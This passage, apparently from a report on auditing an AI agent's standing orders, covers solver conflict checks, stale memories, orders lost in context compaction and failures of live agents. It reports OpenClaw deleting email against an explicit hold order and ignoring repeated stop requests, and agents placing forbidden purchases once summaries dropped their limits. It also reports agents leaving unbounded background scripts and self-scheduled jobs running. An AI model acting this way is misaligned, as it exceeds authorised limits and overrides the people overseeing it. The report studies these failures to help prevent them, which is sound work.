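Writing a formula in a logically equivalent form can hide the conflict. For example, Order 2 could also be written as (*day* ≥ 25 ∧ *pay*) → *approved*, but then it seems to apply whenever the agent pays late in the month. If the check asserts that condition, the solver can set *approved* to true and report no conflict, as if the agent could approve its own payments. The check needs to separate the variables the agent controls from those set by the manager or by outside events.

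Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, defines a conflict as a sequence of inputs for which every possible sequence of outputs breaks at least one rule. In one test, a shop's returns assistant had eleven rules and a "Talk to a human" button. Before the agent had run, a solver took 0.18 seconds to find that pressing the button in the first turn made two rules incompatible. One required an immediate handover, and the other required the agent to ask whether the customer needed anything else before ending.

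Some conflicts appear only when two events are compared, because neither event breaks a rule alone. In another of Shashank's tests, a shop offers free shipping from $50 and also promises that adding items will never lower the total. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50 basket costs $50. A simpler check, which looked only at situations where rules apply, missed this conflict. With Shashank's reference translations, it also missed the planted conflicts in the nine other programming tasks. The fuller search found all ten with those translations, and nine with translations by language models.

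The manager would have a similar problem after adding "Pay no supplier more than $2,000 a month". Four $450 invoices from one supplier stay under the limit, but a fifth would bring the total to $2,250. A check can find this only if the translation includes what the agent has already paid the supplier that month.

### Orders that seem redundant

A solver can also test whether an order adds anything. Suppose the manager writes "Pay the printer's invoices under $200 when they arrive", and the printer is a supplier. The solver looks for a situation in which the agent breaks this order but obeys all the others, such as leaving a $150 invoice from the printer unpaid. Order 1 already forbids that, so no such situation exists and the new order is redundant. The manager should still hear about it, because people rarely write an order that changes nothing. Perhaps the manager wanted the printer paid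 even at the end of the month.

Deleting a redundant rule can be dangerous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a system called VERIMED and applied it to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. A language model translated the requirements into logic, and a solver tested four things:

- whether all the requirements can be true together
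- whether each requirement can ever apply
- whether it is possible to break it
- whether the others already enforce it

The requirements passed the first three tests, but two of them turned out to be redundant. One of these stops the blood pump and sounds an alarm if pressure in a vein line falls below its limit. It looked redundant because another requirement states that the pressure always stays well above that limit. But the alarm is there in case the pressure falls anyway. Hall and Eiers rightly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a requirement, not as proof that it is unnecessary.

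The manager could run into the same problem by adding the order, "If a small invoice arrives after the 25th and I haven't answered, ask Priya." Orders 1 and 2 contradict each other in exactly that situation, so the solver treats the situation as impossible and reports the new order as redundant, even though the agent has no other order for what to do next. Conflicts therefore need to be fixed before anyone relies on a redundancy check.

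VERIMED also shows that a set of rules can contain faults even if the rules can all be true together. Hall and Eiers introduced a fault into each requirement in turn, and every altered set still passed the test for this. In one case, they reversed a requirement to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the fluid is below 33°C. The reversed requirement appears to contradict another one, which calls for disconnection outside the permitted temperatures, but the solver could satisfy both by choosing a normal temperature.

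VERIMED caught 63 of the 64 faults by comparing each altered requirement with the original. This method would help a manager see what an edit to an order has changed, but it can't check a new order, which has no correct original to compare with.

### Several translations of one order

A solver's answer is reliable only if the requirements were translated accurately. VERIMED checks the translation by having the model translate each requirement five times. The solver then searches for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. If it finds none in either direction, the two translations mean the same thing.

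Twelve of the 64 requirements turned out to have more than one meaning. For example, one air-detection limit applied to flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another to "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min, and the solver reported that value. The model then rewrote each ambiguous requirement until all five translations agreed.

The translations can all agree even when the new wording is wrong. One requirement had a pump deliver medicine "at the set rate or set volume", but the model's rewrite allows only the set rate. All five translations agree because the model removed the other option. VERIMED shows the final text to a person, who would need to notice the omission.

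The method can also miss ambiguity that the available variables can't express. VERIMED gives every translation the same list of 85 variables. If the list for the manager's orders had a single variable called *amount*, all five translations of "under $500" would probably agree, even though nobody had decided whether the limit includes sales tax.

Separate translators can share a misreading too. In one of Shashank's tests, a gift card had a $500 cap, and any load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The program had to refuse a load that would take the card over the cap. Under a literal reading, the program must accept a load of $495.01, even though the bonus then takes the card over the cap. Two independent translators and three models writing the program all counted the bonus towards the cap, so the programs refused the load. That reading is sensible but not literal, and the checker certified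 all three programs, which was wrong under the intended reading. The false certificates disappeared when Shashank added a translator told to take the interpretation the others had neglected. Disagreement was a better signal, since all 45 disagreements between translators in tests on hardware designs pointed to a real error.

A solver is perhaps not worth the trouble for a short list of orders, since a capable model can spot conflicts by reading. Across Shashank's ten programming tasks, the models that wrote the code named the planted conflict in 25 of 30 cases. In a separate test on 60 short programming requests that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, a model with no tools asked questions about 56. The solver-based review raised a question backed by a solver result on 34 of the 53 requests it managed to process, but it also provides a case that anyone can check.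 For five orders, asking a good model for a day on which they would clash is probably enough. For hundreds, Xie and colleagues' results suggest that reading everything at once works badly.

### Defaults and exceptions

The manager probably meant the month-end order as an exception to the invoice order. In ordinary logic, a rule without a stated exception holds everywhere, so the two formulas contradict each other. *Answer set programming* is a form of logic in which a rule can hold by default until an exception applies. The two orders might become:

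- Pay a supplier invoice under $500, unless there is a reason to hold it.
- From the 25th, a missing approval is a reason to hold a payment.

The agent now holds the $300 invoice, and there is no contradiction. The manager can also add another reason to hold payments without editing the first rule.

Language models handle rules with defaults and exceptions better when they translate them into answer set programming rather than SMT. On a two-part test of such reasoning in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), answer set programming scored 92.9% and 84.3%, while SMT scored about 35% on both parts, barely better than guessing. SMT did better on some puzzles with fixed constraints, so the better choice depends on the type of rule.

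But writing the month-end order as an exception already decides which order takes priority. If the manager had wanted small invoices exempt from the month-end order, the translation would be wrong but consistent, so a check for contradictions would find nothing. The translator should show the manager that choice before anybody relies on the translation.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used answer set programming to apply written policies to individual cases. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into a logic program once. For each case, another model then extracted the facts, and a solver worked out the answer. On airline baggage fees, three of the four models that extracted facts reached 94% to 100% accuracy this way, but at most 38% when they answered directly from the policy text.

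All four models scored 31% on income tax, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty. They all used the same translated policy, so the most likely explanation is that the translation left out some rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. A solver can't report a missing rule because it works only with the rules it has.

The logic gave no clear benefit on a workplace conduct policy, where the hard part was judging what a message meant. The brevity order has the same difficulty, because deciding whether an email is routine takes judgment, whatever notation is used for the rest of the order.

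Even a perfect translation of the orders depends on correct facts. In one tax case, a model copied $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final answer by $1,956. An office agent that misread a $549 invoice as $449 would pay it even though it was over the limit. Checking the orders in advance can't catch this error, because the invoice doesn't exist yet.

### Merging orders from different people

Agents increasingly load *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files for a type of task. Two useful skills can clash when an agent loads both. In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to find and resolve such clashes in advance by merging the packages.

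The system breaks each skill into separate instructions and gives each one a type, such as format or tool use, and a scope. A language model then labels pairs of instructions as hard conflicts, soft conflicts, repetitions or compatible. A hard conflict means the agent can't follow both instructions, while a soft conflict is between competing preferences, such as short code and long explanatory comments.

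The system chooses a repair based on the label. For a hard conflict, it applies each instruction only in the situation it was meant for, if it can tell the situations apart. Otherwise, it decides which instruction takes priority. For a soft conflict, it writes a joint instruction and checks it against both originals. It merges instructions that repeat each other.

To avoid comparing every pair, SkillFusion starts with those that have the same type and overlapping scopes. It then adds pairs it might have wrongly excluded, such as those with an uncertain type or very similar wording. Huang and colleagues checked three versions against human judgments of 300 pairs, 60 of which were incompatible. They measured cost on a separate collection of 5,216 pairs.

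| Pairs compared | Conflicts found, of 60 | False alarms, of 240 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type and overlapping scope | 36 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Also doubtful exclusions | 50 | 9 | 1.8 |
| All pairs | 55 | 24 | 7.6 |

The strict filter missed 24 conflicts, and telephone engineers' filters also risked missing some. Five of the 24 were between orders of different types. For example, an order about format, such as keeping emails under three sentences, can conflict with an order about content, such as stating the full terms in every contract letter. A filter that compares only orders of the same type would never compare these two.

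Comparing all pairs found the most conflicts but produced worse merged instructions. In a coding test, those instructions kept 72% of the original requirements, compared with 90% for the middle version. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system damaged good instructions by "resolving" conflicts that weren't there. False alarms do less harm if a person reviews each one before the software changes anything.

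Merging did help agents with long lists of instructions. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of instructions in four skills from 20 to 140, success on programming tasks fell from 71% to 28% with the unmerged skills, but only from 83% to 71% with the merged ones. Software still shouldn't merge payment orders unsupervised, because the manager should decide which order takes priority when two clash.

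### Checking a new order before saving it

The easiest time to check an order is when somebody adds it, because that person is present and still remembers why. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a system from Google Cloud that does this for correction rules. An expert reviews a case that the agent got wrong and explains the problem in ordinary language. A language model proposes a rule, and ordinary code then runs a series of checks:

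1. It confirms that the rule has a valid format.
2. It applies the rule's conditions to the case that prompted it. If they don't match, the model broadens them.
3. It applies the conditions to a sample of past cases. If they match cases they shouldn't, the model narrows them, for example to one vendor or a range of amounts.
4. The system allows up to three rounds of this, and warns the expert if unwanted matches remain.
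5. Once the expert approves the rule, the system looks for duplicate identifiers, clashing priorities and overlapping scopes, backs up the old rules, and saves the new one.

The code enforces the checks on past cases, so the language model can't skip them. The published example, which processes invoices, is close to the manager's situation. If the manager wrote the month-end order on July 10, a check like this could list the June payments that the order would have held.

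Omran and colleagues' checks show that a rule is well formed and behaves as expected on a sample of past cases. That does not guarantee the rule is correct, although Omran and colleagues write that it does. If the sample covers only the first three weeks of a month, the month-end order will match none of its cases. The paper also reports no measurements of how many bad rules the system stops.

### What the orders leave out

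Once the month-end exception is in place, the manager's five orders could pass every test for contradictions and still cause errors. None of them covers duplicate invoices, so an agent could pay the same bill twice while obeying them all. Comparing the orders more carefully won't reveal that an exception for duplicates is missing.

Side effects raise a similar problem. The acknowledgement order loops only because some suppliers' mail systems reply automatically. iRuler needed a list of which actions set off which triggers, and SHACR needed a map of the home. An office check would need a similar list, with entries such as "sending an email may bring an automatic reply" and "paying an invoice lowers the bank balance". The check can't find a loop that depends on a link missing from the list.

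Translating orders into formulas can also easily lose information about time. The formulas for orders 1 and 2 have a single *day*, so they can't represent an invoice that arrives at 23:59 on the 24th and whose payment leaves the bank on the 25th. Hall and Eiers note the same limitation in VERIMED, which turns requirements such as "stops and remains stopped" into statements about the present moment.

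The amount of work grows quickly as well. A set of *n* orders has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

| Orders | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 405 | 81,810 | about 11 million |

False alarms grow with the number of pairs. Suppose 1% of the 4,950 pairs among 100 orders conflict, and a checker has the same error rates as the middle version of SkillFusion. The checker would find about 41 of the 50 conflicts and raise about 180 false alarms. Conflicts made up a much larger share of the 300 pairs in Huang and colleagues' test, so a larger share of the alarms there were correct than a manager would see.

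Checking only pairs also misses conflicts that need more than two orders. Shashank gives the example of instructions for a launch email with a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence on the benefit after each one, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, the body has seven sentences and breaks the limit. Using that count, a solver that checks the whole set at once found six instructions that couldn't all be satisfied together, although any five of them could. A language model that judged three finished emails, rather than the instructions themselves, passed every item and called the instructions satisfiable because it didn't count the greeting. Both readings are defensible, so only whoever wrote the instructions can say which was meant.

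A manager who adds an order to 100 that have already been checked only has to compare the new one with each of the others, though a thorough check would also look for conflicts in larger groups that include it. But when Dana leaves the company, nothing prompts a new check because nobody has added or edited an order, and the receipts order still passes every test it passed before.

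## How do orders outlive their purpose, or vanish while still in force?

The receipts order stays the same after Dana leaves, so the agent has to infer from something else, such as an invitation to a farewell lunch, that the order no longer makes sense. Compaction may also drop an order from the summary while the manager still relies on it, and the usual remedy for lost orders can make outdated ones a bigger problem.

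### Facts that change without an announcement

People rarely tell an assistant that something it has stored is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work this out, using 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

Their definition has two parts. Let *v* be a belief that the earlier remark supports, such as "the user cycles to work", let *m* be the later remark, and let *K* be ordinary knowledge of the world. The scenario qualifies if

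*m* ⊨<sub>*K*</sub> ¬*v*,

which means that *m* and *K* together imply that *v* no longer holds, and if nobody says so outright. "I no longer cycle" would not qualify, because a model could spot the change from the words alone.

Some changes are direct, meaning the new remark is about the same subject as the old one. For example, a user who has given Seattle as their home later talks about arranging utilities at a new Portland apartment. Others are knock-on changes, where the new remark is about something else but still affects the old one. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball, so they probably can't cycle to work for now.

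The receipts order could go stale in either way. An email announcing that Priya now approves expenses changes the approver directly. An invitation to Dana's farewell lunch doesn't mention receipts, so the agent has to infer that Dana can't approve them after leaving.

Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they were roughly these:

- *Seeing the change:* Does the user still commute by bicycle?
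- *Rejecting a false premise:* Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- *Acting on the new state:* Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In each pair of results below, the first figure is for direct changes and the second is for knock-on changes. The last row is CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory system.

| System | Saw the change | Rejected the premise | Acted on the new state | Overall |
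|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a special memory system. All these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The low scores for rejecting a false premise are still worrying, because managers forget things too. A manager might write, "Please remind Dana about the three receipts waiting for approval." These results suggest that most of the models would write the reminder even if that were no longer true.

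The question about acting is the closest to a standing order, because under a standing order a receipt arrives and nobody asks whether Dana still works there. It is still an easier test, because the cyclist at least asks about commuting.

Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The system is expected to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. All 400 scenarios contain a change, so the scores don't measure how often a system discards a memory that is still correct. An agent that doubted everything it had stored would do well on the first two questions. Given the receipts order, such an agent might stop sending receipts because Dana took a week off.

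### Why the old fact keeps winning

An agent can find the new fact and still follow the old one. Of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, LightMem scored highest, at 17.8%. When they asked directly whether the old fact still held, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases but still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those. When the question contained a false premise, it failed 99% of the time despite having the evidence.

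The error arose when LightMem stored the new remark. Its search for similar memories found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of these as needing an update, so the old memory stayed alongside the new one. When asked about cycling, LightMem then retrieved the cycling memory ahead of the one about the broken leg.

The receipts order has the same advantage over the farewell invitation. When a travel receipt arrives and the agent searches for related text, an order containing the words "travel receipts" will match much better than a message about lunch will.

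### Revising memory when the news arrives

CUPMEM therefore tries to settle the matter when the new remark arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it:

1. It extracts anything from the new conversation that may have changed, such as the user's health.
2. It searches for older memories that this could affect. The search covers memories on the same subject, memories in related areas (an injury may affect a daily routine) and a general set of possible matches.
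3. A language model labels each of these memories KEEP, STALE, REPLACE or UNKNOWN.
4. When the user later asks for something, CUPMEM treats active memories as current facts and stale ones as history. Where the current value is unknown, it stops the agent from assuming the old one.

With the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from detecting the change and rejecting false premises. On acting, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini without CUPMEM. A standing order is meant to make the agent act, so the overall score probably overstates how well CUPMEM works for standing orders. But GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might use the labels better.

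For the receipts order, UNKNOWN may be the most useful of the four. The farewell invitation is a good reason to stop sending receipts to Dana, but the agent can't tell from it who should get them instead. The agent should hold the next receipt and ask the manager, "Dana seems to be leaving on Friday. Who should approve travel receipts after that?"

Deleting an order too soon can also be a mistake. Once a broken leg heals, the cycling memory may be right again. If Dana is on parental leave, the manager may need a substitute for six months and then want the old order back.

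### Recording the reason, the source and a review date

"Send travel receipts to Dana for approval" gives an agent very little to check. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Send travel receipts to Dana for approval |
| Reason | Dana manages the travel budget |
| Source | The office manager, by chat, on March 3 |
| Review | September 1, or when Dana changes jobs |

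Knowing the reason for an order helps the agent recognise when a change has made it stale. Suppose Dana stays at the company but Priya takes over the travel budget. Dana's mailbox still works, and Dana may even approve the receipts out of habit, so the agent can tell that the order to send them to Dana is stale only if it knows the reason for it. Sometimes the manager can put the reason into the order itself, as in "Send travel receipts to whoever manages the travel budget." The agent then depends on a staff list, which somebody else probably already keeps up to date.

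An agent that records the source of an order knows whom to ask about it. Recording the source also makes errors easier to correct, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored from earlier sessions. The survey describes a study by Kwon in which an agent did worse with a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source than with an empty memory. The agent was confident and had nothing to check the conclusion against. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

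An agent also needs to know where new information comes from. An email saying "Dana has left, please send receipts to this address" could come from the new approver or from a fraudster. A sensible rule might let any credible message pause the order, but allow a redirect only if it comes from the manager or matches the company's own staff list.

Review dates are meant to catch changes that the agent never learns about. PRO-MEMORY could retire a one-off intention once the agent had acted on it, but a recurring order doesn't end when the agent carries it out. People don't reliably revisit their orders, as the unrevised AGENTS.md files in busy software projects suggest.

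How often to review depends on the order. Let *c* be the cost of one review, λ the chance per month that the order goes stale, and *h* the monthly cost of following it once it has. An order that goes stale between two reviews does so halfway through on average, so reviewing every *T* months costs roughly

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

a month. This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*h*)).

Suppose a review costs $2 of the manager's time and each order has a 1 in 24 chance of going stale in any month. If misdirected receipts cost the company $50 a month, the manager should review the receipts order about every six weeks. If an outdated brevity order causes only $1 of annoyance a month, a review every ten months is enough. A single default such as 90 days would be too long for the receipts order and too short for the brevity order.

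If the manager doesn't answer when an order is due for review, the agent's next step should depend on whether the order permits an action or restricts one. If the invoice order lapses, the agent can go back to asking before it pays, which is slower but safe. But if the month-end order lapses, the agent gains a freedom that nobody gave it. Ding and colleagues hold that an agent's authority may narrow over time but should never silently expand. By that principle, permissions can expire by default, but limits should stay until somebody removes them.

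The review question should include a concrete fact, as in "Dana hasn't answered any of the last four receipts. Should they still go to Dana?" That fact gives the manager a reason to think, whereas a manager can easily say yes to "Is the receipts order still correct?" without thinking.

### What existing tests leave out

STALE measures only what a model writes. Ding and colleagues criticize it for testing whether an agent can identify a stale value, rather than whether the agent refrains from a tool call that relies on that value. The criticism is slightly unfair, since STALE's commute question does test whether the model uses the new fact in its advice. But a bad commute plan harms nobody until the user follows it, whereas a receipt is already gone once an agent sends it to the wrong mailbox.

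The gap matters because agents often fail to act on information they have. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled them. Telling an agent once that Dana has left may therefore not be enough. Ding and colleagues also describe the MEME benchmark, on which memory systems scored about 3% when a change to one entry should have carried over to others that depended on it. An office may have several such entries. If the agent also has orders to copy Dana on travel bookings and ask Dana about hotel limits, someone who corrects the receipts order still has to find the other two.

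Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by which operations on stored information they cover. Only 66 dealt with forgetting and 27 with rollback to an earlier state. They call these counts scoping estimates, but the shortage seems real, because it remained after they searched specifically for such work. Essentially none of the benchmark groups they reviewed tests recovery from a bad memory.

Recovering from a stale order means repairing its effects as well as editing its text. If Dana left in May and the manager discovers the problem in July, somebody has to trace the receipts sent in between and get the travellers paid. The agent can help only if it recorded which order led to each message. A fair test would put the order, the farewell invitation and a new receipt in a simulated office and check where the agent sends the receipt. It would also need a version in which Dana is only on holiday,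 so that an agent couldn't pass by distrusting every order.

### How an order gets lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request included "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw began deleting the email anyway. Yue repeatedly told it to stop, using different words each time, and finally ran to the computer to shut it down.

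Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune, in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, that Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. That trial went well. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". The small inbox couldn't have exposed this fault, because the agent's history never grew long enough to need a summary. Compaction doesn't explain why OpenClaw carried on after the later messages telling it to stop.

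Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*, first posted in August 2026. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent could list, read and delete emails. When its history passed 100,000 tokens, a model replaced that history with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to go on, such as "continue", that did not approve any deletion.

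The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). The agent deleted emails in 28 (37%) of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction.

Restating the order in the first message after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13. One reason it didn't fall to zero may be that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned "suggest deletions" into a job of deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicted with the restated order.

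These figures come from one older open model. The 100 sessions combine 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they are less varied than 100 independent sessions would be. The zero before compaction may also slightly overstate the agent's compliance, because the agent was still reading through the inbox and may have had less occasion to delete anything.

### Is the summary to blame, or what it leaves out?

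*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, separated the effect of shortening an agent's history from the effect of losing the limits on what it may do. Five models worked on four simulated tasks. In one, the agent could prepare a purchase from a vendor but had no authority to place a binding order. Each task had a permitted way to finish, but partway through, a tool for the forbidden action became available.

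| What the agent had to work from | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the limits | 0% |
| A summary that left out the limits | 87% |

Each row covers 100 runs. In the purchasing task, agents that had lost the limits placed the forbidden order in 80% of runs.

Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, put the agents under time pressure, and chose four tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Agents can also be expected to ignore limits they can't see. The zero for summaries that kept the limits is more informative, because it suggests that compaction can be safe if the summary keeps the right sentences.

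Agents sometimes cross a limit even when they can still see it. In an experiment on six tasks, Ying and colleagues found that agents crossed visible limits in about 9% of the runs where a tool made this possible. The rate was 55% when the limits were missing. The paper says that restoring the limits eliminated the violations, which was true in a later experiment on ten other tasks.

### Which orders summaries drop

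The inbox and purchasing experiments used instructions that researchers had written. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examined what real users had told their coding agents. The study took 44 sessions that included at least one compaction and used a language model to extract the 269 constraints users had stated beforehand. Another model then judged whether the next summary had kept each one.

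| Kind of constraint | Share the summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All 269 constraints | 19% |

A judge from a different model family put the overall figure at 24.5%, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some of the dropped instructions may also have served their purpose by then, so leaving them out of the summary would have been correct. But to explain a sixfold difference between categories, such errors would have to be much more common in some categories than in others.

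Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without a prohibition, though it may do so wrongly. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that a progress report lists what the agent has done and what remains, so it can read as complete with every prohibition missing. The agent can often recover a lost detail about what it is building by rereading its files, but a remark like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

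A summary of the office manager's orders might also keep one and drop the other. It is likely to keep "Pay any supplier invoice under $500" because that describes work to be done, and more likely to drop "From the 25th, make no payment without asking me" because that limits the work. An agent that had lost only the limit would pay without asking.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the previous one. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

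The loss slowed after the first summary, which kept about 69% of the rules. At that rate, only about 3% would have been left after ten summaries, but 36% were. Differences between models may explain much of this slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, so the remaining rules may mostly be from Claude's runs.

Salle and colleagues couldn't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating they observed had begun before the first compaction. For the coding sessions, they measured only what the summaries contained, not what the agents did next.

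Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses in their wider tests, where summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. Differences between the two studies could account for this. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints, usually at the very beginning, into long conversations that were often unrelated to them. They also used mostly small open models, and their average includes two simple methods that kept almost nothing. The real coding sessions came from Claude Code, and the constraints concerned the work being done. The best commercial model in Wang and colleagues' tests kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints depending on the setting, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform.

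Wang and colleagues also tested what users can do to keep constraints from being lost. Most summarising models kept more of the constraints that came late in the conversation. Repeating a constraint helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of constraints kept from 9.1% to 22.0% in one gpt-oss setup and from 24.4% to 38.3% in another. With either setup, a manager who emphasised the month-end order this way would still lose it more often than not.

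### Keeping orders outside the conversation

A better solution is to store orders outside the text being compacted and add them back afterwards. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each of the user's messages and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the agent received along with the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On test questions with two options, agents chose the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone, which is close to guessing. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction raised violations from 0% to 30% across seven models. In a smaller test, a rule kept in the system message, which the summary didn't replace, was as effective as before.

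OpenClaw's file of standing orders works the same way, since the agent reloads it at every session. After the deletions, Yue's agent promised to save the instruction as a permanent rule and edited MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

Making a lost order permanent can leave it in force after its purpose has ended. Yue's instruction covered one inbox on one occasion and was meant to end once Yue approved the suggestions. As a permanent rule, it has no obvious end. Next month the agent might refuse to file a newsletter without permission, or treat an old approval as permanent. Wang and colleagues' list could have the same problem, because adding constraints as users state them is easier than detecting when a later message cancels one.

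An order given only in conversation tends to drop out of the agent's history, which is dangerous if the order sets a limit but occasionally convenient if it has outlived its use. The agent rereads an order in a file every session, and the order looks as current as it did when the manager wrote it. If the file says that Dana approves receipts, the agent reads this each morning, even after Dana has left and the agent's history no longer mentions the departure.

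Keeping orders in a file and corrections only in the chat is especially risky, because the corrections can disappear while the orders remain. Suppose the manager mentions in the chat that Priya will handle receipts from now on. The agent complies until compaction drops the remark or a new session begins. It then follows the old order in the file and sends the next receipt to Dana. To the manager, the agent seems to have forgotten a plain instruction, but it is following an older one.

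The agent should immediately write a correction in the same file as the order. It should mark the old order as replaced, with the date and the name of whoever replaced it, and keep the old text as history so that somebody can later work out why the May receipts went to Dana. Ding and colleagues point out that a fact the user wants removed may survive in logs, summaries and shared memories, and that an old summary can outweigh newer evidence because a search finds it more easily. If the agent also keeps a note saying "Dana handles travel", correcting the file alone may not be enough.

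## What has to be caught while the agent is running?

Suppose the manager has resolved every conflict in the file and replaced Dana with Priya. The agent could still pay a supplier too much or answer the same supplier a hundred times, because some faults depend on events that the orders don't describe:

- **Outside parties.** A supplier can turn on an automatic reply at any time, and the acknowledgement order then starts to loop.
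- **Overlapping runs.** Suppose the manager has added the $2,000 monthly limit per supplier, and the agent has already paid one supplier $1,500. Two $400 invoices arrive within a minute and start two separate runs. Each run looks up the total, calculates that its own payment would bring it to $1,900, and pays. The supplier has now received $2,300.
- **Timing.** A run due on the evening of the 24th may start on the 25th, when the month-end order applies.
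- **Failed schedules.** The job that should wake the agent may never start.

An advance check can show that these problems are possible, if its designer thought of them, but it can't show the manager when one is happening.

### Two weeks with live agents

In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues saw several such faults in practice, which they report in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run any command on their machines. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

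OpenClaw could start an agent without a message, either through jobs scheduled for set times or through a "heartbeat" that, every 30 minutes by default, prompted the agent to check for anything needing attention. Both were buggy, and scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire". An update during the study fixed part of the problem. Often a person had to notice the failure and restart the job, or tell the agent to check its email.

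Such failures are easy to overlook. When a heartbeat finds nothing to report, OpenClaw hides the agent's reply, so an owner who hears nothing can't tell whether the agent found nothing or never ran. OpenClaw keeps a history of each job's runs, but the owner has to check it. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, the scheduler blocks a misconfigured job before it starts and sends a single alert. This is better, but the alert is still easy to miss. For important jobs, the manager could ask for a short message even when there is nothing to report, and set a calendar reminder outside the agent's system to check that it came.

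In another test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also started a project of their own, a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash. The instruction had no stopping condition, so in a sense the agents did what it required.

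Ash stopped after about three minutes when asked to keep checking its files until nothing changed. But when a researcher asked it to write the time of each check into a file and watch that file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it said that resources would be wasted and the scripts would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

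A real conversation can also look like a loop. Before these tests, an owner shut Flux down because two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

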